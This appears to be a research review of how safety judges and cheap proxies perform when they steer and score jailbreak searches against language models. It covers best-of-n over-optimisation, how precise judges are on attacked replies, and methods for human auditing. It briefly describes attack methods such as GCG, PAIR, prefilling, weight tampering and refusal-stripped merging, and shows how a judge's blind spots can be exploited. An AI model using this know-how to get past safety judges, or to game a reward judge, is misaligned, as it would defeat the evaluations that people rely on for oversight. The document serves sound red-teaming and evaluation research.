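True value can follow four courses as selection gets stronger, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Which one occurs depends on the highest-scoring replies, because best-of-n selects almost nothing else. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the expected true value of the selected reply as

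V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

Q(u) is the average true value of replies at rank u, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. At n = 64, half of the weight is on about the top 1% of replies, so a judge can rank the other 99% perfectly and still be a bad guide for a search.

The result also depends on how common very large scoring errors are. Gui and colleagues analysed a score equal to the true value plus independent error. If the errors are normally distributed, more selection keeps helping. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a somewhat longer tail, the benefit levels off. If huge errors are common enough, the highest scores are almost unrelated to true value, and the selected reply is no better than a random one.

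Picking the highest-scoring reply can do worse than picking at random if the judge's errors are largest on the worst replies. Red-teaming could easily meet this condition, since a confused or garbled reply is harmless, and therefore a failure for the search, but may get almost any score. In one simulated case where selection eventually failed, the score still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

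Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. In red-teaming, the contest is between harmful and harmless replies. Suppose that both sets of scores are normally distributed, that harmful replies score higher on average, and that the scores of harmless replies vary more. The harmless replies then catch up at roughly

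n* = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

In this invented comparison of two judges, harmful replies have an average score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmless replies have an average of 0:

| Standard deviation of harmless scores | AUC | Draws until harmless replies catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.95 | about 66 million |
| 2 | 0.91 | about 90 |

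The two judges would get almost equal ratings in an ordinary validation study, but the second fails after about 90 draws. The formula is approximate and ignores how common each kind of reply is. This omission matters when harm is rare, because harmless replies then have many more chances to get an extreme score.

Declines were uncommon in the real data Gui and colleagues examined. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, such as maths and programming, using 32 replies per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of replies was correct less often than average. The ordinary measure of ranking accuracy predicted these cases about as well as their measure of the top ranks did.

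This is reassuring for modest selection among ordinary replies. But 32 replies can't reveal a fault in the top 0.01%, which matters only after thousands of draws. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of replies can rule out a later decline. The replies were also ordinary attempts at a correct answer, not the output of an attack that changes what replies look like.

### Human labels on attacked models

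*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety judges on the replies that attacks produce. It used 100 requests drawn at random from HarmBench and four open target models with about 1 to 32 billion parameters: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. It compared five attacks:

- Direct prompting: the request stays unchanged, and the model answers it repeatedly.
- GCG: a search adds characters that make a compliant opening more likely.
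- GCG-REINFORCE: a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide the search.
- PAIR: a second language model rewrites the request after reading the replies.
- Best-of-N: the search makes small random changes to the request, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the reply a judge rates most harmful.

A version of StrongREJECT, trained to score replies directly, first screened all the replies. People then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. The research team labelled 2,370, and paid workers who had passed a short test labelled the rest. The team checked 90 of the workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

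The scale ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a reply counted as harmful at 3 or above. Level 3 means partial compliance, with major caveats or incomplete instructions. Labellers ignored whether the content would work, so a reply with useless instructions could still count as harmful. This standard is looser than the one Souly and colleagues used, which should have made false positives less common.

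Even so, people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, so StrongREJECT's precision on these replies was about 22%. The paper swaps the percentages, reporting 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but its counts and its chart of the ratings both show that most replies were harmless.

Four other judges then scored the labelled replies: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. For this test, the researchers took equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each combination of attack and target model, so guessing would be right half the time. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma.

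A different cut-off would not have solved the problem. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack (0.5 is chance). It was highest for GCG and lowest for GCG-REINFORCE, the attack guided by a judge's scores. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, but the attacks also differ in other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Human ratings of harm also stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed. The judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, and late replies were no easier to judge than early ones.

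The ranking of attacks also changed. On Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision. An attack that makes thousands of attempts is especially likely to collect false positives, as in the base-rate example.

This correction suits a search that stops at its first flag, but it is too strict for one that collects many. If each flag has an independent 8% chance of being real, 35 flags on the same request give a 95% chance that at least one is real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per request. However, if the replies are near-copies of one another, their flags may all be false for the same reason.

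### What the screening hides

Because people labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, the near-chance results don't apply to replies in general. Suppose that a target model gives 1,000 replies. StrongREJECT rejects 900, all of them plain refusals, and flags 100, of which 22 are harmful. A second judge gives every refusal a low score but ranks the 100 flagged replies at random:

| Replies used to test the second judge | AUC |
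|---|---|
| The 100 flagged replies | 0.50 |
| All 1,000 replies | 0.96 |

The low AUCs are therefore compatible with judges' much better results on fixed test sets, where many of the replies are easy to classify. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. A search restricts the range in the same way, since it discards refusals and keeps whatever scores well, so the low AUCs are closer to how a judge would perform during a search. They would match exactly only if the search used StrongREJECT as its filter.

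The screening also makes the flat harm ratings hard to interpret. Suppose an attack gets 100 flagged replies out of 10,000 early on and 2,000 out of 10,000 later, and 22% of the flagged replies are harmful each time. The number of harmful replies would rise from 22 to 440, but a chart of the labelled replies would be flat. The paper acknowledges that the screening probably removed most refusals, and suggests that attacks stop models from refusing without making the answers more harmful. The flat ratings are evidence against a steady increase in severity, but they don't show that the attacks achieved nothing.

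The study also cannot measure recall across all replies, because nobody labelled the ones StrongREJECT rejected. If StrongREJECT tended to miss an attack's harmful replies, that attack would look weaker than it is, and multiplying by precision would not correct that.

### Agreement among judges

Using several judges would help if they made different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures agreement with a score based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If p is the share of judges that call a reply harmful, then

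agreement = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores about 0.19, and an even split scores 0. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous, but their verdicts were mostly wrong.

Another test held out one judge and selected the replies that all the others had judged wrongly. If the judges made independent mistakes, the held-out judge would be about as accurate on these replies as on the rest. For three of the judges, accuracy fell from between 51% and 59% to between 17% and 30%. A majority vote can't remove errors that most of the judges share. Using difficult replies probably makes the judges look more alike than they would on ordinary ones, but difficult replies are also where a second opinion would be most useful.

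The paper also offers a subset of 41 requests on which the judges were more accurate, about 70% on average. The researchers chose these requests because the judges' measured accuracy on them was high, so part of the improvement may be luck and could disappear on new replies. A test limited to easily judged requests may also leave out subtle kinds of harm.

### When two success rates are comparable

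Some differences between success rates would remain even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. First, both rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, so testers need to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests they want to draw conclusions about, and under what conditions the attack runs, including how many attempts it gets. Second, each rate must measure its quantity accurately, which requires a suitable set of requests as well as a reliable judge.

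The number of attempts can change a comparison in surprising ways. Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 chat models on 100 requests, using 49 settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. They drew 49 replies per request under each setting. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the chance that a single reply succeeded stayed near 20% under most settings. The chance that at least one of 49 succeeded rose with randomness, because successes were spread over more requests. An invented extreme case makes the reason clear:

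| How successes are distributed over 100 requests | Success with one reply | Success with the best of 49 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 requests always succeed and 80 never do | 20% | 20% |
| Every request succeeds 20% of the time | 20% | over 99.9% |

Both columns are correct. A developer can use the results for one reply per request to see what happens when a user asks once, and the best-of-49 results to assess the risk from a persistent attacker.

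Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as an elaborate attack. A comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the smaller Llama 2 chat model, with about 50 attempts per request, reported a success rate of 88% for the best method and below 60% for most of the others. The baseline used unmodified requests with only one attempt each, and it succeeded 31% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the unmodified requests 50 times and got 83%. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the apparent advantage over the baseline may have come from the extra attempts.

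The same comparison shows how a set of requests can fail the second condition. It included ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked these requests against the OpenAI policy that answering them was meant to violate. Answering would clearly violate the policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe, even if the judge is accurate.

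The choice of judge can also change how models rank. In another cited study, switching from a rule-based judge to one based on ChatGPT reversed the order of two Claude models.

### When one judge selects and grades

If a search uses the same judge to pick the best of many replies and to grade it, any false positive among the replies counts as a success. A separate scorer can pick the reply instead.

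Chouldechova and colleagues compared the two arrangements on their Llama 2 replies and found that success rates were only modestly lower when a separate scorer did the selecting. But the scorer and the judge probably share many errors, because their developers trained them in the same way, on different examples from the same source. The small difference is therefore weak evidence that using one judge for both jobs does little damage.

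Shared errors could hide a large problem. Suppose that all 49 replies to a request are harmless and the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies:

| How the search selects a reply | Chance of a false success |
|---|---|
| The judge selects and grades | 63% |
| A scorer with unrelated errors selects, and the judge grades | 2% |
| A scorer with the same errors selects, and the judge grades | 63% |

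The small difference in the experiment could mean that most successes were real, or that the scorer gave high scores to the same harmless replies that the judge counted as successes. The success rates don't show which explanation is right, because the judge gave the final verdict in both arrangements. To find out, people would have to label the selected replies.

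## Cheap attacks as predictors of expensive ones

It is easier to rank target models with a proxy signal than to steer a search with one. A developer might want to know which of ten versions of a model is hardest to break, without running a full search against each one. The signal only has to put the versions in the right order. Its errors also don't build up from round to round, because no search is choosing inputs to raise the score.

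### Thirty-three models and seven million attempts

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 33 open models with 300 harmful requests. It combined six attack methods into one simulated attacker: GCG, its offshoot AmpleGCG, AutoDAN, BEAST, PAIR and a collection of human-written jailbreaks. This attacker tries 727 inputs per request, or about 7.2 million across all the models. Its success rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the 727 inputs works.

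They compared the ensemble with three cheap tests. Direct prompting sends each request once, unchanged. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply. An embedding-space attack alters the numbers that represent the input inside the model, so it requires access to the model's weights. For models from six families, the order under each cheap test matched the order under the ensemble as follows:

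| Cheap test | Seconds per request | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 1 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Prefilling | 1 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Embedding-space attack | 5 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Both coefficients measure how closely two rankings agree. Ignoring ties, a Kendall coefficient of 0.83 means that direct prompting and the ensemble put about 11 in 12 pairs of models in the same order.

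The ensemble took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one high-end graphics processor. At that speed, 300 requests take six days per model, compared with five minutes for direct prompting.

The simplest test did best, even though it rarely succeeded. Most models complied with fewer than 5% of the plain requests, and the ensemble succeeded on almost every request against the models that complied more often. The simplest test's lead over the embedding-space attack may be due to chance. With 24 unrelated models, for example, the 95% confidence interval around 0.94 would run from about 0.86 to 0.97.

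### A good ranking with a poor fit

Spearman's coefficient uses only the models' positions in each ranking. If d is the difference between a model's two positions and n is the number of models, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

The ordinary linear correlation, Pearson's, instead measures how close the success rates themselves come to a straight line. The two can differ a lot, as in this invented example:

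| Model | Success with plain requests | Success of the ensemble | Prediction from the best straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 10% | 44% |
| B | 1% | 30% | 45% |
| C | 2% | 60% | 47% |
| D | 4% | 90% | 50% |
| E | 40% | 99% | 103% |

The two rankings are identical, so Spearman's coefficient is 1. Pearson's is only 0.67, because model E lies far to the right of the other four, which are close together. The straight line predicts nearly the same value for A and D, although the ensemble breaks D nine times as often as A. The line also predicts an impossible value for E.

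Beyer and colleagues found much the same pattern. The linear correlation for direct prompting was small across model families. Among versions of Llama 3 8B it was 0.62, or an R² of about 0.38, which is far below the trial-level R² that medical researchers want. Prefilling and embedding-space attacks, which succeed more often, gave a better linear fit.

The study's headline figures don't show this difference. The preprint's abstract reports a linear correlation of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.94 for direct prompting and embedding-space attacks together. In the workshop version's abstract, Beyer and colleagues give 0.86 and 0.97. The figures cited here are from the preprint. Its full text attributes the 0.94 to direct prompting across model families, and the 0.87 can't describe the same comparison.

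A developer can choose between two versions of a model from their ranking alone, but needs the actual rate at which attacks succeed to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A developer who sees a model fail on 4% of plain requests has little reason to expect that an attacker will succeed on 90%.

### When almost every plain request fails

Direct prompting ranked the models better than the other tests did only with 50 or more requests. With fewer, the embedding-space attack did better. If a model complies with 1% of plain requests, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no successes, which makes the model look the same as one that never complies. With 300 requests, that chance falls to 5%.

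More robust models need larger samples, as Beyer and colleagues expect. If the true success rate is 0.1%, 300 requests have a 74% chance of producing no success, and about 3,000 are needed for a 95% chance of at least one. Some fairly old models are already close to that rate. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that four of eight models replied safely to between 99% and 100% of plain requests from AdvBench, the set from which Beyer and colleagues took their requests. Two of the four scored 99.8% and one scored 100%, a difference of less than one reply in 300.

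Sending each request 100 times might distinguish such models. Even if that took 100 times as long, the test would still be 17 times faster than the ensemble. But Beyer and colleagues took only one reply per request, with no randomness in the wording, so their results don't show whether repetition improves the ranking.

### What the comparison validates

Beyer and colleagues compared whole attack campaigns across models to test directly whether a model that fails more plain requests also fails more often under a determined attack. Agreement between a classifier and human labels on individual replies can't answer that question. Their study is one of the few with run-level evidence.

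Most of this evidence concerns differences between models, which Schultzberg calls cross-system validity. A developer often also needs to know whether a change that lowers the plain failure rate lowers the rate under attack. The closest test of this compared versions of Llama 3 8B saved after different amounts of training with circuit breakers, a safety-training method. The plain and ensemble success rates generally moved together, so a developer might use plain requests to decide when to stop training. However, any two measures that fall steadily during training will be correlated, so ten versions from one run are much weaker evidence than ten separate runs would be.

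The models are also closely related. Six of the 24 released models in the study are built on Mistral 7B. Besides these 24, the study uses only training versions of a single Llama model. Beyer and colleagues describe all the models as having fewer than 10 billion parameters. Two of them, phi-4 and Mistral Nemo, are somewhat larger, but none is near the size of a leading commercial model.

No person labelled the replies in this study, so its outcome is itself a proxy. In both the cheap tests and the ensemble, an attempt counted as a success if the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 both flagged the reply. If these classifiers tend to wrongly flag one model's style of reply, that model will look weak in both. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found both classifiers unreliable on attacked models' replies. Even if the pair wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless replies, with independent errors, the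 ensemble's 727 tries per request would produce at least one false success on 52% of the requests that never get a harmful reply.

### Support from related models

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of unreliable judges by using a multiple-choice test scored against an answer key. The researchers trained 65 versions of Llama 3 8B to lose hazardous biology knowledge, then used the test to measure how much of it each of 11 attacks brought back. Across these versions, the success of any two attacks through the model's input had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.97, so a version that was weak against one was usually weak against the others.

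Some tests that alter the model itself and take little compute also predicted the results of these input attacks. One removes the least important 15% of the model's weights, and another briefly trains the model on harmless text. Both predicted the results of a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, though less closely. Brief training on biology papers recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack in 64 of the 65 versions. Unlike plain requests, this training could therefore give a developer a cautious estimate of how bad an attack might be.

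All 65 versions came from one original model, and most were successive stages of the same eight training runs. In a separate jailbreaking experiment, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and input attacks, but they tested only nine models, which is too few to rule one out.

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found a correlation of 0.969 between models' attack success rates on general and specialised search data. This suggests that a model's weakness to an attack can carry over from one dataset to another, but the comparison used the same kinds of attack on both.

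### Where the ranking breaks down

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, got a very different result while using the same two classifiers and the same rule that both must agree. They studied model merging, which adds a skill to a model by combining its weights with those of a specialised version. They tested six models with an added mathematics skill, first on 400 plain requests and then on 50 of those requests under attack. For five of the six, the success rates with plain requests and with a set of public jailbreak templates were:

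| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 22–24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14% | 70% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14% | 14% |

The rank correlation in this table is about 0.03. Gemma looks safest on plain requests but fails on most of them under attack, while Phi-4-mini looks among the least safe and is the most robust under attack. Five models are too few to establish that the true correlation is zero, but gaps of 40 points or more are too large to result from sampling only 50 requests. Judging errors probably don't explain the gaps either, since the two-classifier rule matched Ma and colleagues' hand labels on 84 of 100 replies.

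Part of the disagreement with Beyer and colleagues may come from the choice of models. The five in the table all fail on at most 14% of plain requests. The larger study included models that comply with almost anything, and those are easy to rank. The sixth model, from Mistral, was unsafe both with plain requests and under attack, so including it would probably raise the correlation.

The studies also define an expensive attack differently. The ensemble counts as successful if any of its six methods works, while Ma and colleagues scored each attack separately and found that results differed between attacks. Without the added skill, Gemma failed on 64% of requests with the templates and on none with a short run of GCG. A single ranking from a cheap test can't predict both results.

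Ma and colleagues also merged three models with versions stripped of their refusals, which makes it possible to compare changes instead of levels:

| Model | Rise in success with plain requests | Rise in success with GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 points | 6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 points | 12 points |
| Mistral-7B | 11 points | 18 points |

Plain requests predicted the direction of the change under attack every time, but the model with the largest rise on plain requests had the smallest rise under attack. With three models and 50 attacked requests each, this could be chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that a larger change on plain requests means a larger change under attack.

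*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that models with higher scores on a general knowledge test were better at refusing openly harmful requests but more likely to comply when an attack disguised the request in meaningful language, possibly because they follow instructions better. Ranking models by how well they refuse plain requests may therefore favour some of the models most exposed to this kind of attack.

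### Larger models and agents

Another complication is that some newer and larger models seem safer under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues' benchmark tested eight open models on 264 requests. The average rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7% under attack, but the rate fell for Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. These models may detect the form of a known jailbreak and refuse it, or fail to interpret the altered request. The automated evaluator may also have missed harmful replies in unusual formats.

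The benchmark averages over single attempts, so an attack that backfires lowers the result. Scoring an ensemble as successful whenever any of its attacks succeeds would largely hide this effect. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) also reports that jailbreaks substantially changed the safety ranking. Llama models that looked robust under direct prompts became much less safe, while some results for Claude models improved. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed attacks mostly failed, while attacks that adapt to the target were much more successful.

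Plain chat requests are an even weaker guide to the behavior of agents, which act by calling software tools. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) gave one model the same harmful requests in both settings, and the model refused 58% of them as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) suggests that refusals don't fall by the same proportion in every model, so ranking models by their chat refusals could also mislead. In its tests of five models with 2,304 prompts, a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. In the worst cases, 66% of the requests that a model refused in chat still led to an unsafe action.

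### Which inputs fail

Even a perfect ranking of models doesn't show where each model is weak. Maple and colleagues broke their results down by type of harm:

| Type of harm | Unsafe replies to plain requests | Unsafe replies under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% |
| Intellectual property | 14.1% | 22.7% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.1% | 16.1% |
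| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% |

A tester who relied on plain requests would concentrate on sexual content and give little attention to violent crimes and weapons, the two areas where attacks raised the rate most. Across the benchmark's 11 types of harm, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.48.

The exact rates are uncertain because the evaluator makes mistakes. On a set of human-labelled replies, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Its false-flag rate must be far lower on the benchmark as a whole, since otherwise even a perfectly safe model would score 37.9%. We can't calculate the true rates without knowing how much lower it is. Under attack, the rates for the 11 types of harm differ by only eight percentage points, so the evaluator's errors could easily change their order.

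A search needs even finer information, because it has to choose between different wordings of the same request to the same model. Direct prompting tests only the original wording, and a refusal counts as a failure whether a small change would get a harmful answer or no change would.

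## Checking a signal before and during a search

Testers need to check a signal on the search it will steer. A reasonable check has six steps:

1. Write down what counts as harm.
2. Have people label a random sample of the search's own replies, including some that the signal did not flag.
3. Test the signal again on the replies that aren't refusals.
4. Compare whole runs to see whether a higher signal goes with more harm.
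5. Keep labelling random replies while the search runs.
6. Confirm the finds with a judge that did not steer the search.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate studies, several of them outside red-teaming.

### Fixing the criterion

Wan and colleagues distinguish between criteria that measure whether the model did what the request asked and those that measure whether the result could cause harm. In one of their tests, a model asked for fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the best GPT-4o judge treated it as parody. A written criterion should settle such cases before anyone labels a reply.

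Testers should also fix the cut-off for success before they see the results, because otherwise they can choose which success rate to report. When Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more on a five-point scale as successes, the attack succeeded on 4.6% of replies. When they counted only scores of 5, the success rate on the same verdicts was 1.3%.

Even with a clear criterion, labellers can judge only what they can verify. Wan and colleagues note that a programmer can tell whether code would work but may believe an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. They recommend reporting the labellers' expertise along with the judge's instructions, model version and cut-off.

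### Labelling the search's own replies

Judges can do well on replies from a real red-teaming test. *SIRAJ* (2025) reports that its judge matched the researchers' labels on 94 of 100 random test cases from attacks on agents built on GPT-5-mini. This figure doesn't give the judge's precision or recall, which depend on how many cases were unsafe and how many of the six errors were false alarms rather than missed unsafe cases.

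*DDOR* (2026) has a more informative design. It shortens prompts step by step to find what makes a model refuse harmless requests, using a small classifier to detect refusals. Three experts labelled 400 replies drawn from the search, 200 classified as refusals and 200 as non-refusals. They found that six of the first group were not refusals and that none of the second group were. Refusals are easier to recognise than harm, but the same design works for any signal.

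The second group matters because labelling only flagged replies, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, can't reveal what a signal misses. Suppose that a search produces 20,000 replies and the signal flags 400. People read a random sample from each group:

| | Replies | Read by people | Found harmful | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 60 | about 240 harmful |
| Unflagged | 19,600 | 300 | 0 | 0 to about 196 harmful |

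The upper limit of 196 comes from the rule of three. If none of n random replies is harmful, the true share of harmful replies is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because with a higher share, the sample would probably have included at least one. For a sample of 300, that limit is 1%, and 1% of 19,600 is 196. The signal's recall could therefore be anywhere from 55% (240 of 436) to 100%.

At a minute per reply, this audit takes less than seven hours. Establishing a tighter limit takes much longer. To show that the signal missed at most 24 harmful replies, a tenth of the number it found, people would have to spend about 41 hours reading 2,450 unflagged replies and find no harmful ones.

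Readers can save time by concentrating on unflagged replies that aren't refusals. If 18,000 of the 19,600 are refusals and all 300 audited replies come from the other 1,600, the upper limit for that group falls to 16. This assumes the refusals are real. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 random replies that a small language model had labelled as refusals, and judged by majority vote that 136 (27%) contained a substantive answer. These were mostly hedged answers to questions with a rating scale, so the error may be rarer for harmful requests. Testers should still read some of the supposed refusals.

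### Testing among the replies that don't refuse

A signal can look accurate simply because it recognises refusals. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compared two judges on 2,376 replies from a Gemini model. The judges agreed on whether a reply was a refusal 97.9% of the time, but the first marked 152 replies (6.4%) as unsafe compliance and the second marked 413 (17.4%).

The second judge called 413 replies unsafe, including 147 of the 152 that the first judge called unsafe. This would happen if the judges ranked replies in much the same order but required different amounts of practical detail before calling one unsafe. Either judge could then guide a search, but testers would have to choose between their cut-offs before reporting a success rate. If the two sets had barely overlapped, at least one judge would probably be a poor guide for the search too.

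Testers should therefore calculate precision, recall and AUC on non-refusals alone, as well as on all replies.

### Combining many scores with a few labels

A search scores every reply, but people can label only a few. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses both. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyse a version that can be written as

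estimated harmful share = H + λ × (F_rest − F_sample)

H is the share of the labelled sample that people call harmful. F_sample is the share the signal flags in that sample, and F_rest is the share it flags among the unlabelled replies. The weight λ sets how much the signal affects the estimate. At 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at 1 it is the signal's rate minus its average error in the sample.

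Suppose people label 1,000 random replies from the same search and find 18 harmful (1.8%). The signal flagged 26 of these 1,000 (2.6%), but only 374 of the other 19,000 (1.97%). The sample happens to contain unusually many flagged replies, so it probably contains too many harmful ones as well. With a λ of 0.57, the estimate falls to

1.8% + 0.57 × (1.97% − 2.6%) = 1.44%

For a yes/no signal and a large number of unlabelled replies, the best weight λ is close to the share of flagged replies that are harmful minus the share of unflagged replies that are harmful. If those shares are 60% and 0.2%, the difference is about 0.6, and adjusting for sample size gives 0.57. A signal unrelated to harm would get a weight of 0.

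The formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper make it possible to compare methods. Suppose that 280 of the 20,000 replies are really harmful, 240 of them flagged and 40 not. With 1,000 random labels, the standard errors are:

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correction by recall and false-positive rate | 0.38 |
| Human labels alone | 0.37 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.33 |
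| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.57 | 0.27 |

Reaching 0.27 with human labels alone would take about 1,900 labels. Correcting the signal by its recall and false-positive rate does slightly worse here than ignoring the signal. Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples this correction is always less precise than the prediction-powered estimate, even with λ fixed at 1.

The method needs a random sample, so the correction will be wrong if testers label whichever replies look suspicious. They can sample some groups more heavily if they weight each label by the inverse of the reply's chance of selection. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses such weights when earlier results influence which comparisons people label next. In the audit of 400 replies, each labelled reply represents 4 replies if it was flagged and about 65 if it was not. That audit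 has roughly the same standard error as the best method in the table, with fewer than half the labels.

Very small labeled samples are risky. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that prediction-powered estimates can be worse than ordinary ones when labels are scarce, and its software requires at least 15 labels. That minimum is far too low when harm is rare. If 1.4% of replies are harmful, a random sample of 15 will contain no harmful replies about 81% of the time.

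### Comparing whole runs

Schultzberg proved that agreement on individual replies doesn't show that a higher score means more harm across whole runs. Lee and colleagues tested the commercial judge Jev on fixed replies and then while training language models to be safer. The dangerous error in their experiments was rewarding a model for a harmful reply that Jev passed as safe, whereas in red-teaming it is rewarding the attacker for a harmless reply that the judge flags as harmful.

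Their protocol has four stages:

1. Before training, fix the judge's questions and a confidence threshold.
2. Measure the judge's errors on fixed sets of replies.
3. Train with the judge as the reward and track the harm it misses.
4. Have people audit replies from late in training.

Jev returns a probability p that a reply is harmful, and Lee and colleagues define its confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p. They set the confidence threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which at least 95% of the confident verdicts on 100 labelled replies were right. Systems that use such a threshold send only the less confident verdicts to a stronger judge, so no other judge checks the confident mistakes.

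In the second stage, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have cut the confident misses to 1.9%, but the stronger judge would have had to check 63% of all replies instead of 19%.

#### Passed harm as a share and as an amount

For the third stage, Lee and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A separate classifier, Qwen3Guard, marked which replies were harmful but had no influence on the reward. They then measured the harm that Jev confidently passed in two ways:

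- Share: confidently passed harmful replies divided by all harmful replies.
- Amount: confidently passed harmful replies divided by all replies to harmful requests.

The table compares the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299 in two of the Llama runs. One run used Jev's probability as the reward, and the other used a yes/no verdict derived from that probability.

| Reward | Harmful replies | Share passed | Amount passed |
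|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Yes/no | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |

The share of harm that Jev misses rose in both runs, but only the model with the yes/no reward produced more of that harm. With the probability reward, the model produced less harm of every kind, and the share rose because the harm that Jev catches fell fastest. A rise in the share is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned to exploit Jev's mistakes.

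The amount fell in all 11 runs with the probability reward, significantly in seven. It rose significantly in both runs with the yes/no reward, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Those two runs used the same Llama model, so the evidence against yes/no rewards is limited. Both runs still improved on HarmBench, where the share of requests that got a harmful reply fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have approved the reward.

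The yes/no reward may have done worse because it gave the model less to learn from. Training compared eight replies to each request. Under the yes/no reward, all eight got the same score in 92% of groups for harmful requests. With the probability reward on Llama, this happened in 70% to 75% of groups.

Lee and colleagues also used WildGuard, an open classifier, as the reward. Passed harm barely changed when measured with Qwen3Guard, but with a second reference judge it rose in both runs, significantly in one, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the replies behind that rise began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content. Qwen3Guard classified very few of them as unsafe, so using it as the only reference judge would have hidden the problem.

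#### The human audit

Two people then labelled 200 replies from the end of two Llama runs that used the probability reward. The sample included 60 replies that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged. Only 8 of the 60 (13.3%) were harmful by the final human label, so Qwen3Guard had greatly overstated how much harm Jev missed. The audit covered only late replies, so it can't confirm that the amount of missed harm fell during training.

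Across the whole audit, human annotators marked as harmful ten replies that the cheap judge had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger judge in some of the runs, caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, the same reply. This suggests that a more capable judge may miss the same harmful replies as a cheap one. But the two annotators didn't agree that any of the ten was harmful, and their agreement across the audit was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.21), so some of the ten may be human errors or borderline cases.

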